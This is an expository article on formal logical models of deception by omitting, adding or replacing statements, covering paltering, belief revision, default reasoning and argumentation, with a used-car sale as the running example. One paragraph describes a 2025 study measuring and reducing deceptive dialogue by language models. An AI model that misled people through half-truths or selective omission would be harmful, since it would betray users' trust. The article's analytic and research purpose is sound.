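# Formal models of deception by omitting, adding and replacing statements

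## How true statements can deceive

Deception, in the everyday sense, is causing someone to believe, or keep believing, something false. Lying is the best-known way to do this, but a speaker can also deceive while saying only true things, by choosing which ones to say. Philosophers, logicians and economists have built formal models of how this works. Most of these models start with a set of facts and a set of statements, and are used to work out which false conclusions a hearer will draw from the statements.

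A used-car buyer asks whether the engine has given any trouble. The seller answers that the car started without difficulty yesterday, in bitter cold, and drove well, but knowingly omits that it has been in the repair shop twice in the past month. The buyer concludes that the engine is reliable. Every sentence of the seller's answer is true, so checking them one by one would not reveal the deception. Todd Rogers, a professor at the Harvard Kennedy School, described a version of this case to the Los Angeles Times (2016) and contrasted it with a seller who keeps quiet when the buyer remarks that the engine presumably runs well.

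### Lying, misleading and deceiving

On the most widely accepted definition, a person lies when they make a statement to someone else that they believe is false, intending the other person to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) explains that an honest mistake is therefore not a lie, because the speaker believes the statement, and that a lie is still a lie even if nobody believes it.

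"Deceive" is a success verb, like "persuade". A speaker who doesn't cause a false belief has only tried to deceive. A person can also deceive without making a statement, for example by wearing a wedding ring while unmarried, or by packing a bag as if for a holiday in order to catch a thief. "Mislead" is the loosest of the three words. Some philosophers use it for causing false beliefs, whether or not on purpose, so it suits a report whose author may not have meant to deceive anyone.

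Heidenreich's (2016) review of the logical literature, *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, adds the condition that the deceiver must supply some evidence from which the victim draws the false conclusion. In the encyclopedia's examples, Andrew does not deceive Ben if he makes Ben believe in English vampires by operating on his brain, but he does if he writes a book that purports to prove that there are vampires in England and the book convinces Ben. Because deception works through the victim's own reasoning, a model of it needs some account of how the victim reasons.

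A lie can fail to deceive even when the hearer believes it. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta thinks his comrade Gris is hiding with cousins, but tells his interrogators that Gris is in the cemetery. Gris happens to be there, and the guards arrest him. Ibbieta lies, but the guards form a true belief about where Gris is.

A true statement can deceive. Suppose John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with him the night before. If John concludes that Mary has not seen Valentino, she has deceived John without lying.

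Ibbieta did deceive the guards, but only about his own sincerity. In *Deception and the Nature of Truth*, Lynch concludes from a similar case that deception is always about some particular matter. We can't say whether a report deceived until we specify which proposition is at issue.

Mary's technique, and the car seller's, has two common names. A half-truth is a statement that the speaker believes true and makes so that the hearer will infer something the speaker believes false. (Dictionaries also apply the word to partly false statements, but a fact-checker can find the false part of those.) Negotiation researchers use the term paltering, which *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016) defines as the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression. In the paper's example, a recruiter has found only one suitable candidate, Claire. While negotiating the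 offer, the recruiter tells her that more than 100 people applied and that the ten with the strongest credentials got interviews. Both statements are true, but they suggest that the recruiter has other suitable candidates. The recruiter would be lying if they said that three others would do just as well. If Claire herself remarked that there must be many other good candidates, staying silent would be what Rogers and colleagues call a lie by omission.

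In a survey of experienced negotiators on a Harvard executive course, 52% admitted to paltering. People who palter tend to think it is more ethical than lying, but targets who find out judge it about as harshly as lying.

### The oath

A witness who swears to tell the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth can break that oath in different ways. Let the record T be the set of true propositions that bear on the matter at hand, and let the report R be the set of propositions the speaker puts forward. An omission is a member of T that is missing from R, and it breaks the promise of the whole truth. An insertion is a false proposition added to R, and it breaks the promise of nothing but the truth. A substitution replaces a truth with its negation, or with another falsehood incompatible with it, and breaks both promises.

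The car seller could have used any of the three methods. He omitted the shop visits. He could instead have admitted both visits and added a mechanic's guarantee that does not exist. Or he could have replaced the truth with a falsehood by saying that the car had never needed a repair.

No witness can keep the oath literally, because nobody can recite every relevant truth. Most omissions are harmless, such as the seller not mentioning the colour of the floor mats. Omitting the shop visits matters because of what the buyer will conclude without knowing about them, and comparing T with R cannot by itself show what the buyer will conclude.

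The same is true of the difference between a seller who palters and one who keeps quiet. Both leave out the same truth, but the palterer also adds a statement to R, which gives the buyer a premise to reason from. Rogers and colleagues expect paltering to work better than silence for roughly this reason, since silence works only if the hearer already holds the mistaken belief or fails to ask. In an earlier experiment they describe, which simulated the sale of a computer with a faulty hard drive, some buyers asked no direct question, and none of them learned of the fault.

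A person can also state something by staying silent. Fallis (2018), in *Lying and omissions*, holds that not speaking may be lying if others can construe it as a communication. In the California case *People v. Meza* (1987), for example, a prospective juror stayed silent and did not raise his hand in response to questions. The court treated this as a negative answer, and he was guilty of perjury. For such a case, R has to include a proposition that nobody uttered.

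### Chisholm and Feehan's eight kinds

In 1977, the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan published the classification that most later work builds on. It sorts deception into eight kinds by what the deceiver does and how this affects the hearer's beliefs. The deceiver either does something (deception by commission) or lets something happen by failing to act (deception by omission). The hearer either gains or keeps a false belief (positive deception), or loses a true belief or never gains one that was within reach (negative deception). Most of the examples below come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and the rest use the car sale.

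| Effect on the hearer | The deceiver acts | The deceiver fails to act |
|---|---|---|
| Gains a false belief | The seller talks about the cold morning, and the buyer comes to think the engine has been trouble-free. | An employee knows that the company forced its chief executive out for mismanaging funds, and lets a friend believe a news story about a resignation for health reasons. |
| Keeps a false belief | The buyer already thinks the engine has never needed work. The seller takes the repair bills out of the glove box before the buyer can look there. | A parent does not correct a child's belief in Santa Claus. |
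| Loses a true belief | Someone deliberately distracts a forgetful person, who then loses a memory for good. | Someone sees the forgetful person about to get distracted and does not step in. |
| Does not gain a true belief | Someone hides a section of the newspaper so that another reader will not learn of a harmless earthquake abroad. | Someone who knows about the earthquake does not mention it. |

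Philosophers dispute much of this table. One objection is that negative deception is not deception. Not knowing the capital of Estonia differs from thinking it is Riga, and hiding the newspaper produces only ignorance. Lynch disagrees, citing the shell game, in which the con man moves the shells until the victim loses track of the penny and guesses. The victim need not believe anything false, yet the con man seems to have deceived him. Fehige and Wessels (2019), in *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It*, count causing ignorance and causing false belief as deception, along with merely weakening a true belief or strengthening a false one, but note that most writers treat false belief as the paradigm case.

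The shell game is a good example, but the con man actively does something. The broad sense of "deception" also counts everyone who knows about an earthquake and doesn't mention it as a deceiver, which is the case in the bottom right-hand corner of the table. *The Morality of Deception* defends a principled distinction at about this point, between lying or misleading and merely not revealing what one knows, though it grants that silence can deceive in some contexts. The narrower sense, which requires a false belief, is more useful for judging reports, because every report leaves its readers ignorant of something.

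The other dispute is about whether deception must be intentional. Chisholm and Feehan allow deception by accident. Suppose Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul expects a talk on C. S. Lewis. On their view she has deceived him, but many other philosophers say she has only misled him. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* takes a middle position, that a person deceives when their behaviour has the function of misleading, whether or not they intend it to. The philosopher Thomas Carson, who requires intention, accepts that no definition will match everyone's intuitions about every case, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Lying and Deception*. A modeller therefore has to choose one sense of "deception" and state which it is.

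Sakama and Caminada (2010), in *The Many Faces of Deception*, translated the eight kinds into a logic of action and belief. In the formulas as Heidenreich reproduces them, a speaker who deceives by commission says something he believes false, and a speaker who deceives by omission fails to state the truth. The car seller said nothing false, so he fits only the omission formula, even though he deceived mainly through what he said. Half-truths therefore need their own formula, which Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014) give in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, along with one for withholding.

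### Propositions, worlds and beliefs

The models use a few terms from logic. A proposition is the claim a declarative sentence expresses, and it is either true or false. "The car was in the shop" and its German translation express the same proposition. Questions and orders don't express propositions.

A possible world is a complete way things could be, in which every proposition is either true or false. We can model it as a row of truth values. Let C be the proposition that the car drove well in the cold yesterday, and S the proposition that it was in the shop in the past month. These two propositions give four possible worlds (n independent propositions give 2ⁿ), and in the actual world both are true.

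A proposition is a logical consequence of a set of premises if it is true in every world where all the premises are true. The seller's report, R = {C}, rules out the two worlds where C is false and leaves two others, one where S is true and one where S is false. The buyer's conclusion, not-S, therefore doesn't follow from the report, and neither does S.

If every member of R is true, the actual world is among the worlds that R leaves open, so everything that follows logically from R is also true. A hearer who starts with no false beliefs and draws only logical consequences therefore cannot reach a false belief from a true report. Deception by true statements depends on something the hearer adds, such as an earlier false belief, a rule of thumb ("a car that starts in that cold has a sound engine"), or the assumption that the seller would have mentioned any repairs. Conclusions based on rules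 of thumb or such assumptions are usually defeasible, meaning that further premises can cancel them, which cannot happen in monotonic inference.

A belief set is the set of propositions a person accepts at a given time. Logicians often assume that it contains all its logical consequences, which is true of no actual person but keeps the mathematics simple. B₀ is the hearer's belief set before the report, and B₁ is the belief set after it. A false belief f that the hearer gains is in B₁ but not in B₀, and a true belief t that the hearer loses is in B₀ but not in B₁.

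The remaining effects in Chisholm and Feehan's table are harder to detect. When the hearer keeps a false belief, f is in the belief sets from both before and after; when the hearer continues to miss a true one, t is in neither. Detecting these effects requires a third set, B*, which holds what the hearer would have believed had the speaker behaved otherwise. The seller who empties the glove box sustains a false belief only because the buyer would otherwise have found the bills and given it up, so f is missing from B*. B* could be the buyer's beliefs after a full and honest answer or after no answer at all, and the choice can change the verdict on the same report.

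A model of deception by report has to specify four things: the facts, the report, how the hearer reasons, and what the speaker believes and wants. In the car sale, changing any of these can change whether the seller's answer counts as deception. If the engine had needed no repairs, the remark about the cold would have led the buyer to a true conclusion. If the seller had mentioned the shop visits, the buyer would probably have offered less or walked away. A warier buyer might have noticed that the seller never quite answered the question, and asked to see the bills. A dealer who had owned the car for two days and knew nothing of its history could have given the same answer and left the buyer with the same false belief without telling a half-truth.

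## Listing the facts and comparing the report with them

To compare a report with the facts, we need a list of the facts. Each item should be a separate proposition that could be true or false whatever the other items are. Five are enough for the used car:

- a: The seller is the car's first owner.
- b: The car started and drove well in bitter cold yesterday.
- c: The engine has a new timing belt.
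- d: Engine trouble put the car in the repair shop in the past month.
- e: The front tyres are worn.

All five are true, so the record is T = {a, b, c, d, e}. The letters b and d replace the C and S used earlier. The seller's report is R = {b}.

The omissions are T − R, the statements in T that are not in R, which here are a, c, d and e. R − T contains all the falsehoods, but it can also include true statements that are not in the record, such as a remark about the colour of the floor mats. If the seller makes a substitution by denying the repairs, R contains ¬d, the negation of d, instead of d.

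### The 243 possible reports

On each of the five questions, the seller can state the truth, state the opposite, or say nothing, which makes 3⁵ = 243 possible reports. Of these, 2⁵ = 32 contain no falsehood, because on each question the seller either states the truth or says nothing.

| Kind of report | Number |
|---|---|
| Silence | 1 |
| The full record | 1 |
| Some of the truths and no falsehoods | 30 |
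| A mixture of truths and falsehoods | 180 |
| Only falsehoods | 31 |

A fact-checker who tests statements one at a time will find nothing false in any of the 32 reports. There are eight in which the seller mentions the cold start and leaves out the repairs, because a, c and e can each be included or left out. His actual answer is the shortest of these eight. With ten facts instead of five, there are 59,049 possible reports, of which 1,024 contain no falsehood.

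Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, use the same three options to study deception by chatbots. In one scenario, where a seller tries to get a buyer to come and see a house with five features, they write the state of the world as a row of ones and zeros, one for each feature. They write the seller's message the same way, with a dash for each feature the seller omits. In this notation the car is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and the car seller's answer is (–, 1, –, –, –). If he denied the repairs and told the truth about everything else, his report would be (1, 1, 1, 0, 1).

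Someone has to turn the seller's sentences into rows like these, and the result shouldn't depend on how the seller groups claims into sentences. "It drove well in the cold and has had no engine trouble" is one false sentence, but splitting it gives one true sentence and one false one. *A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements* (2026) formally requires that a score for how well a statement fits the facts not depend on how its parts are grouped. Splitting everything into separate facts before comparing stops the seller's grouping from affecting the result, but the result still depends on how the modeller divides the facts. If the modeller had listed the two visits to the shop as two items, leaving them out would count as two omissions. Measures of how far a report is from the truth have the same weakness.

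### Where a falsehood can go

Suppose the seller recites all five facts and then adds that the car has not been in the shop for engine trouble. R now contains both d and ¬d. In classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so his report implies that the car has no engine, and also that it has nine. Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, points out that there is therefore exactly one contradictory set that contains all its own consequences, namely the set of all sentences. A seller who contradicts himself about the tyres and a seller who contradicts himself about the repairs end up with the same one. (A real buyer would just ask which of the two statements was true.)

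So the seller can't add a falsehood about the repairs to the full record; he has to replace d with it. He can add a falsehood without removing anything only if it concerns a question that the record does not settle. For example, he could claim that a mechanic has guaranteed the engine (g). The five facts do not settle whether there is a guarantee, so {a, b, c, d, e, g} is consistent, and g is an insertion.

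But g is an insertion only because the list leaves out guarantees. A buyer may well care about them, and then the absence of a guarantee is a sixth fact, ¬g, which belongs in the record. A seller who claims a guarantee then omits ¬g and states its opposite, which is a substitution. If the record answers every question on the list, every false answer to a listed question is a substitution, so a modeller who finds an insertion may be working with a list that is too short. With six questions, each of which the seller can answer truthfully, answer falsely or skip, there are 729 possible reports, and 64 of them contain no falsehood.

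### Why one truth can't simply be deleted

As long as the record is a list, the seller can leave out d by crossing it off. Leaving it out is harder when we also include what follows from the list. Logicians write Cn(A) for the set of all logical consequences of a set A, and call a set K closed if it contains all its consequences, so that K = Cn(K). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the philosopher Isaac Levi read a closed set as everything a person is committed to believing, whether or not they have thought of it. We can similarly read Cn(R) as everything the seller has committed himself to by giving his report.

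Take just b and d, the cold start and the repairs. If we count logically equivalent sentences as one, the closed set Cn({b, d}) has eight members:

- b
- d
- b and d
- b or d
- if b then d
- if d then b
- b if and only if d
- a tautology, such as "b or not b", which is true whatever the facts are

If we cross off d, the set still contains b and "if b then d", which together imply d. ("b and d" would also imply it.) To remove d for good, we also have to cross off either b or "if b then d".

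There are two ways to do this that remove no more than necessary. We can keep b, along with "b or d", "if d then b" and the tautology, or we can keep "b if and only if d", along with the two conditionals and the tautology. A seller would obviously keep b, because people say that a car drove well in the cold, not that it drove well in the cold if and only if it had been in the shop. But this is a fact about sellers, and the two options are equally good logically.

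In a more natural example from Gärdenfors, a database contains four sentences: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, the bird comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. It follows that the bird is white. If the bird turns out to be black, we have to give up at least one of the four sentences, and we need something other than logic to decide which.

A seller who wants to hide d has the same problem. Suppose he mentions that the car spent last Monday at Rossi's, and also that Rossi's takes only cars with engine trouble. He has not stated d, but the buyer can work it out. A d-kernel is a minimal set of sentences that implies d. To keep his report from implying d, the seller must leave out at least one sentence from every d-kernel, and there may be several d-kernels. Because a report can imply a truth without stating it, we should look for omissions in T − Cn(R),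 the truths that neither appear in the report nor follow from it. A seller who has told the buyer both facts about Rossi's has not omitted the repairs.

We should not close T as well. The five facts allow 32 possible worlds, and 2³¹ propositions (a little over two billion) are true in the actual one. If the seller states a, b, c and e and leaves out only d, exactly half of these follow from his report. Measured against the closed record, he would therefore have omitted more than a billion truths, nearly all of no interest to anyone. In the encyclopedia's example, a person who believes that Shakespeare wrote Hamlet is also committed to believing that either Shakespeare or Dickens wrote it, but this second belief has no independent standing. A belief base lists the beliefs that have independent standing, without their consequences, and T works best as a list of this kind.

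### Contraction, expansion and revision

The theory of removing and adding sentences in a closed set goes by the name of belief revision or theory change. Most of it builds on a paper by Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), *On the logic of theory change*. Its usual subject is a person who changes their mind, but two of the three had earlier studied changes in legal codes, and the mathematics works for any closed set of sentences. We can apply it to an account of a car. There are three operations on a closed set K:

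- Expansion, K + x, adds the sentence x and everything that then follows. It removes nothing.
- Contraction, K ÷ x, removes x, along with enough other sentences that x no longer follows.
- Revision, K ∗ x, adds x and removes whatever would contradict it.

Omitting a truth is a contraction of the full account, and inserting a falsehood is an expansion of it. Expansion always has exactly one result, but contraction can have several, as the cold start and the repairs showed, so somebody has to choose. Alchourrón and colleagues studied a method called partial meet contraction, which finds all the largest subsets of K that do not imply x, selects the best of these by whatever standard suits the case, and keeps the sentences that all the selected subsets share. For b and d there are two such subsets. If we select only the one that contains b, we get Cn({b}). If we can't decide and select both,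 only "if d then b" and the tautology remain.

The closed set of all five facts has sixteen such subsets, one for each possible world in which d is false. Only one of them keeps a, b, c and e, and selecting it has the same effect as removing d from the list.

Revision can be built out of the other two operations. To add x safely, first remove its negation and then add x:

K ∗ x = (K ÷ ¬x) + x

This is the Levi identity. To deny the repairs, the seller adds ¬d, so he first has to remove d (the negation of ¬d):

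Cn(T) ∗ ¬d = (Cn(T) ÷ d) + ¬d

If the contraction keeps the other four facts, the result is Cn({a, b, c, ¬d, e}). Formally, a substitution is an omission followed by an addition. The omission has to come first because adding ¬d while d is still there produces the set of all sentences, and no later removal can recover the original account from it. The order matters less with a list. The list {a, b, c, d, e, ¬d} is contradictory, but we can still see which two items clash and cross one off.

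The identity also covers falsehoods that conflict with d without being its negation. Suppose the seller says that the car hasn't left his garage all month. To add this, he must remove everything that implies the car left the garage, including both the trip to the repair shop and yesterday's drive in the cold. He would then lose the drive, his best selling point, whereas he could keep it if he simply denied the repairs, because that denial conflicts only with d.

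Even so, the basic rules for revision do not guarantee that the other facts are kept. The encyclopedia describes a revision that obeys all the rules but keeps only the new sentence and its consequences whenever that sentence contradicts the old set. A seller who revised like that would deny the repairs and never mention the tyres, the belt, the cold start or the previous owners. Rohit Parikh and others have proposed extra conditions that protect information unrelated to the new sentence. Since the five facts are logically unrelated, these conditions keep a, b, c and e in place when the seller denies d.

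An omission may later come to light. Suppose the record contains a further fact p, that the shop replaced the fuel pump because of last month's engine trouble. Since p implies d, the seller can't leave out d without leaving out p. Then the buyer finds a bill, and the seller admits that the car was in the shop. By Recovery, one of the rules for partial meet contraction, the buyer now has the whole record back, because removing a sentence from a closed set and adding it again restores everything. The contracted set still contains "if d then p", so p comes back along with d.

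Recovery is the most disputed rule in the theory, and the encyclopedia has a good counterexample. Someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. They learn that the book is a novel and stop believing that she had any children. A reliable source then tells them that she did have a child. They should believe this, but they have no reason to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter. Contraction on a list does not follow Recovery. If we cross off d and p and then write d back in, p is still missing. This seems right for the seller, who has corrected one omission by admitting to the visit but has still said nothing about the pump.

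Hansson (2009), in *Replacement*, combines the operations into one that removes a sentence x from a set and adds a sentence y. Contraction is the case where y is a tautology, which adds nothing, and expansion is the case where nothing is removed. The two sentences do not have to conflict. A car can have both repairs and a guarantee, so revising the seller's account to include the guarantee would leave the repairs in, while replacing the repairs with the guarantee takes them out. By the definitions used here, this replacement is an omission plus an insertion, because the falsehood is not about the repairs. Hansson proves that replacement can produce results that neither partial meet contraction nor partial meet revision can.

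### Deciding what belongs in the record

So far the record has contained only five facts, a number chosen for convenience. The philosopher F. H. Bradley seems to have thought that only the whole truth about everything is really true, as Susan Haack mentions in *The Unity of Truths and the Plurality of Truths* (2005). By that standard every report omits nearly everything and the seller is no worse than anyone else, so a useful record needs a limit on which facts it includes.

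Courts have a practical one. Fulda (1989), in *The Logic of the Whole Truth*, uses the logic of questions to define the phrase in the witness's oath, in a way that fits the precedents of the US Supreme Court. The whole truth can't mean the whole story, because witnesses may only answer the questions put to them, and may not speculate or add irrelevant material. Nor can it mean the absence of falsehoods. "Nothing but the truth" already covers that, and strictly speaking so does "the truth", because if we join a witness's statements with "and", one false statement makes the whole thing false. What is left is to define the whole truth by the questions, so that the record contains the true answers to what the lawyers ask. The rules about which questions they may ask then also affect the record, and Fulda later used the same logic in *The Logic of "Improper Cross"* (2000) to model a lawyer's objection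 to a question in cross-examination. (Linguists have a related idea, the question under discussion, which nobody needs to have asked aloud.)

Listing only the facts that answer the questions asked keeps the record short and fairly easy to agree on. It also means that a witness can keep back something important because nobody thought to ask. Clift, a forensic scientist, gave evidence against a man called Preece, who went to prison. Clift had left out a fact that was in his own first report to the police, and nobody had asked him about it. Years later, an investigation found that his evidence had fallen short of the accuracy and objectivity required of an expert witness. Yet Clift omitted nothing if the record covers only what he was asked. Most people would want the record to include more when the questioner may not know what to ask, as with lawyers questioning an expert or a buyer who knows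 nothing about engines.

In *The Whole Truth and Nothing but the Truth*, Haack (2011) uses relevance as the criterion instead. She is concerned with how people mislead by telling only part of the relevant truth, and a fact can be relevant even if nobody asks about it. She also distinguishes two meanings of "partially true". A report is true in part if some of it is true and some of it is false, and it is part of the truth if all of it is true but something is missing. Of the 243 reports on the car, 180 are true in part, and 30 are part of the truth (31 if we count silence). The seller's answer is part of the truth. If he had denied the repairs and told the buyer everything else, his report would have been true in part. Neither property is enough to make a report a half-truth in the sense used here, which also depends on what the seller wants the buyer to infer.

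The seller says the same thing in every row of this table, R = {b}, and only the limit on the record changes:

| What goes in the record | T | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on the list | a, b, c, d, e | a, c, d, e |
| Facts relevant to the state of the engine | b, c, d | c, d |
| The answer to "Has the engine given any trouble?" | d | d |
| The answer to "Does it start in the cold?" | b | None |

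In the last row, the seller has told the whole truth. In the row above it, he has left out the only thing the buyer asked for and supplied something else. The second row contains an omission that hurts the seller, since mentioning the new timing belt would have helped him sell the car. T − R doesn't distinguish this omission from that of the repairs.

Relevance also matters when the report contains falsehoods. If the seller tells the truth about a, b, c and e and denies d, four of his five statements are true. But if the buyer asked about engine trouble, he got a false answer, and the truth about the tyres does not make up for it. *A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements* describes earlier work that separated relevance from truth for this reason.

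Another option is to ask the same questions of every text, such as who, what, when, where and why. This is convenient when there are thousands of texts and nobody can list the facts for each one. A fixed list of questions is better at finding missing details about an event the text describes than at finding an event it leaves out. It would probably not catch the car seller. He said what the car did and when, and the questions might show that he didn't say where he drove it or why, but the repairs are a separate event.

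A modeller must also decide whether the record should contain everything that is true or only what the speaker knew. *On Partial Truths in Science* (Gęgotek 2011), a reply to Haack, lists several reasons why scientists end up with only part of the truth. They may leave something out on purpose or by accident, they may not be interested in it, or it may be impossible to find out. T − R is the same in all these cases. For the dealer who has had the car for two days, d is an omission if the record contains all the relevant facts, but not if it contains only what he knows. The full record is better for judging whether the buyer was misled, because the buyer is just as badly informed whether or not the dealer knew d, while a record of what the dealer knew is more useful for judging him.

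It's best to choose the questions before reading the report, because changing them can create or remove an omission. Otherwise, the reader can always make the questions fit an existing opinion of the seller, either by asking about another fact he didn't mention or by narrowing the questions until his report answers them in full.

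## Choosing how the hearer draws conclusions

The car seller's answer was true, so the buyer's false belief about the engine must depend partly on how the buyer reasons. Logicians have several models of a hearer's reasoning, and the same report can mislead the hearer in one model but not in another.

### A hearer who draws only valid conclusions

Suppose that after the report the hearer believes everything that follows logically from the report and her earlier beliefs together, so that B₁ = Cn(B₀ ∪ R). This hearer has two important properties:

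- Truth preservation: if every member of B₀ and R is true, then every member of B₁ is true.
- Monotonicity: if R is part of a longer report R′, then Cn(B₀ ∪ R) is part of Cn(B₀ ∪ R′).

The first property holds because, as with the seller's report on its own, true premises never rule out the actual world. For monotonicity, any proposition that follows from B₀ ∪ R is true in every world where all of B₀ ∪ R is true. These worlds include every world where all of B₀ ∪ R′ is true, so the proposition also follows from B₀ ∪ R′.

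If the seller reports only part of the record, the buyer therefore believes only part of what she would believe after hearing all of it. If her earlier beliefs are true, both what she believes and what she misses are true. After hearing b (the cold start), she still doesn't know about d (the repairs), but she has no false belief about them.

The result is different if one of her earlier beliefs is false. Suppose she believes "if b then ¬d" because she thinks a car that drives well in bitter cold has had no engine trouble in the past month. The seller truthfully tells her b, and she validly deduces ¬d. But b and d are both true, so the conditional is false, and so is her conclusion.

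Even then, we can't blame the omission for the buyer's belief in ¬d. By monotonicity, she would also have deduced ¬d from the full record. She would have deduced d too, and everything else from the contradiction. If B* is what she would have believed after a full answer, ¬d is in both B₁ and B*, so leaving out the repairs appears to have made no difference. A real buyer who heard about the repairs, however, would give up her theory about cold starts.

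Hearers who believe whatever they are told cause the same problem for logicians who study announcements. In van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues' *On the Logic of Lying*, a hearer who wrongly believes p and then learns that p is false ends up believing everything. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011) considers other hearers, including one who ignores any announcement that contradicts her beliefs and one who revises her beliefs to fit it. A buyer of the first kind wouldn't believe the seller even if he later confessed to the repairs.

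A model can also let the hearer hold a contradiction without drawing every conclusion from it. *The Dynamic Turn in Paraconsistency* (Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch, 2026) adds a third truth value for propositions that are both true and false. A card player who hears that Cath holds clubs, and then that she doesn't, has conflicting information only about that card. Cath can resolve the conflict by showing the card.

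### Conclusions that more information would cancel

If we tell someone that Tweety is a bird but not that Tweety is a penguin, they will probably conclude that Tweety can fly. Caminada (2009), in *Truth, Lies and Bullshit*, uses this example to explain why deception by true statements depends on nonmonotonic (defeasible) reasoning. Withholding information makes a classical reasoner miss some inferences and a nonmonotonic reasoner draw some wrong ones. He says classical logic would not allow the mistake about Tweety, which is right unless the hearer already believes that all birds fly. Sakama and Caminada also conclude that deception is inherently nonmonotonic.

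The hearer needs no false belief to go wrong about Tweety. She thinks that birds normally fly, which is true. We can write this as a default rule: if something is a bird, and nothing implies that it can't fly, conclude that it can. She applies the rule in four steps:

1. She collects what she takes as certain, namely the report and her firm background beliefs, such as that penguins are birds that can't fly.
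2. She looks for a rule whose starting condition is met. Tweety is a bird, so the rule about birds qualifies.
3. She checks whether anything she has accepted implies that Tweety can't fly. Nothing does.
4. She adds the conclusion that Tweety can fly, and repeats steps 2 to 4 until no rule adds anything new.

If the report had mentioned that Tweety is a penguin, she would have stopped at step 3, so her conclusion is defeasible.

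Now suppose the car buyer has a default rule: if a car drives well in bitter cold and nothing implies recent engine trouble, conclude that there has been none. She then concludes ¬d from b alone, but only d from b and d together. This time the omission makes a difference, because ¬d is in B₁ but not in B*.

Default rules can also conflict. Suppose the seller mentions that the car spent Monday at Rossi's, and the buyer thinks that cars at Rossi's usually have engine trouble. If she applies the cold-start rule first, she concludes ¬d, which blocks the rule about Rossi's. If she applies the rule about Rossi's first, she concludes d, which blocks the cold-start rule. Logicians call each resulting set of beliefs an extension. A cautious buyer believes only what is in every extension, so she has no opinion about d. To make her believe ¬d, the seller has to keep quiet about Rossi's as well as the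 repairs, even though being at Rossi's does not prove engine trouble.

### Treating silence as a denial

A traveller who sees no 9.15 train in the timetable concludes that there isn't one. The traveller is making the closed-world assumption, which is that whatever a report neither states nor implies is false. To apply it, we list the basic propositions, cross off those that follow from the report, and add the negations of the rest to the report.

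For the car, the basic propositions are a, b, c, d and e. A buyer who makes the closed-world assumption concludes ¬a, ¬c, ¬d and ¬e from R = {b}. She thinks the seller is not the first owner, the engine has no new timing belt and has had no recent trouble, and the front tyres are not worn. Each omission gives her one false belief. The first two beliefs make the car seem worse than it is. An omission misleads this buyer as much as a substitution, because she believes the same thing about the repairs whether the seller leaves them out or denies them.

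The buyer's conclusions depend on which propositions we choose as basic. If we replace d on the list with "the engine has been trouble-free", the seller's silence leads the buyer to conclude that the engine has given trouble, which is true. The basic propositions should therefore be things that people would mention if they were true, just as a timetable lists only the trains that run. The assumption can also fail when a report contains "or". If the seller says that the shop worked on the engine or the brakes, the report doesn't imply either one on its own, so the buyer concludes that both are false, which contradicts the report.

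Few hearers treat every silence as a denial. In *People v. Meza*, the court took the prospective juror's silence as a "no" only to the questions put to him. We can restrict the closed-world assumption in the same way. A buyer who expects a seller to mention engine trouble, but not worn tyres, would conclude from the seller's silence that the engine has no trouble (¬d), but would conclude nothing about whether the tyres are worn (e).

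### Arguments and rebuttals

Some reports give reasons for and against a claim. An argumentation framework represents these as a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. The hearer labels each argument accepted, rejected or abstained, following three rules:

- She may accept an argument only if she rejects everything that attacks it.
- She may reject an argument only if she accepts something that attacks it.
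- She may abstain only if she accepts none of its attackers and does not reject all of them.

A labelling that obeys all three rules is complete. Caminada's example has three arguments about a bank:

- A: Hortis Bank is about to go bankrupt, because of its mortgage-backed securities.
- B: The state will save Hortis, because the finance minister promised that it would.
- C: Not even the state has enough money to save Hortis.

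C attacks B, and B attacks A. Nothing attacks C, so the hearer can't reject it. She can't abstain either, because that would require an attacker she hasn't rejected. She must therefore accept C, which forces her to reject B. Since B is A's only attacker, she must then accept A.

Bob knows all three arguments, and Alex knows only A. Bob wants Alex to stop believing that the bank will fail, so he tells Alex about the minister's promise and does not mention C.

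| Arguments Alex knows | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accepted | | |
| A and B | Rejected | Accepted | |
| A, B and C | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted |

The minister did make the promise, so Bob has told Alex something true. By Caminada's definition, Alex even knows more than he did before, because someone with A and B is more knowledgeable about A than someone with only A, even though the person with both reaches the wrong conclusion. Caminada calls this consequence controversial.

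The framework determines what someone with Bob's arguments should think, not whether the bank will fail. If the state somehow finds the money, Alex's new belief is true, and Bob has tried but failed to deceive him about the bankruptcy.

Two arguments can also attack each other. In another of Caminada's examples, a speaker tries to persuade a friend to visit by saying that the newspaper predicts good weather. The speaker knows that the newspaper's forecasts are notoriously unreliable and that the much better television forecast predicts rain. If the friend hears both forecasts but not how reliable they are, we can treat each forecast as an attack on the other. This gives three complete labellings: accept the newspaper forecast and reject the television forecast, do the reverse, or abstain on both. Telling the friend which forecast is better removes the newspaper's attack and leaves only the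 labelling that accepts the forecast of rain. Mentioning the television forecast without saying that it is more reliable would correct only part of the omission.

A missing rebuttal can have the same effect even when nobody is hiding it. Caminada worked with a non-profit organisation concerned with oil depletion, and often met officials who knew that, according to official figures, proven reserves would last 40 years. Almost none of them knew the rebuttal from a small group of independent geologists, which was that OPEC countries had inflated their figures in the 1980s, when production quotas depended on reported reserves. This is one person's experience, but the officials were in the same position as Alex after Bob had spoken to him.

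### Ranking the possible worlds

We can also model a hearer by ranking possible worlds according to how plausible she finds them. In *Dynamic Logics of Belief Change* (2015), van Benthem and Smets explain default rules this way. Someone who accepts that birds normally fly ranks the worlds where Tweety is a flightless bird as less plausible, but still possible.

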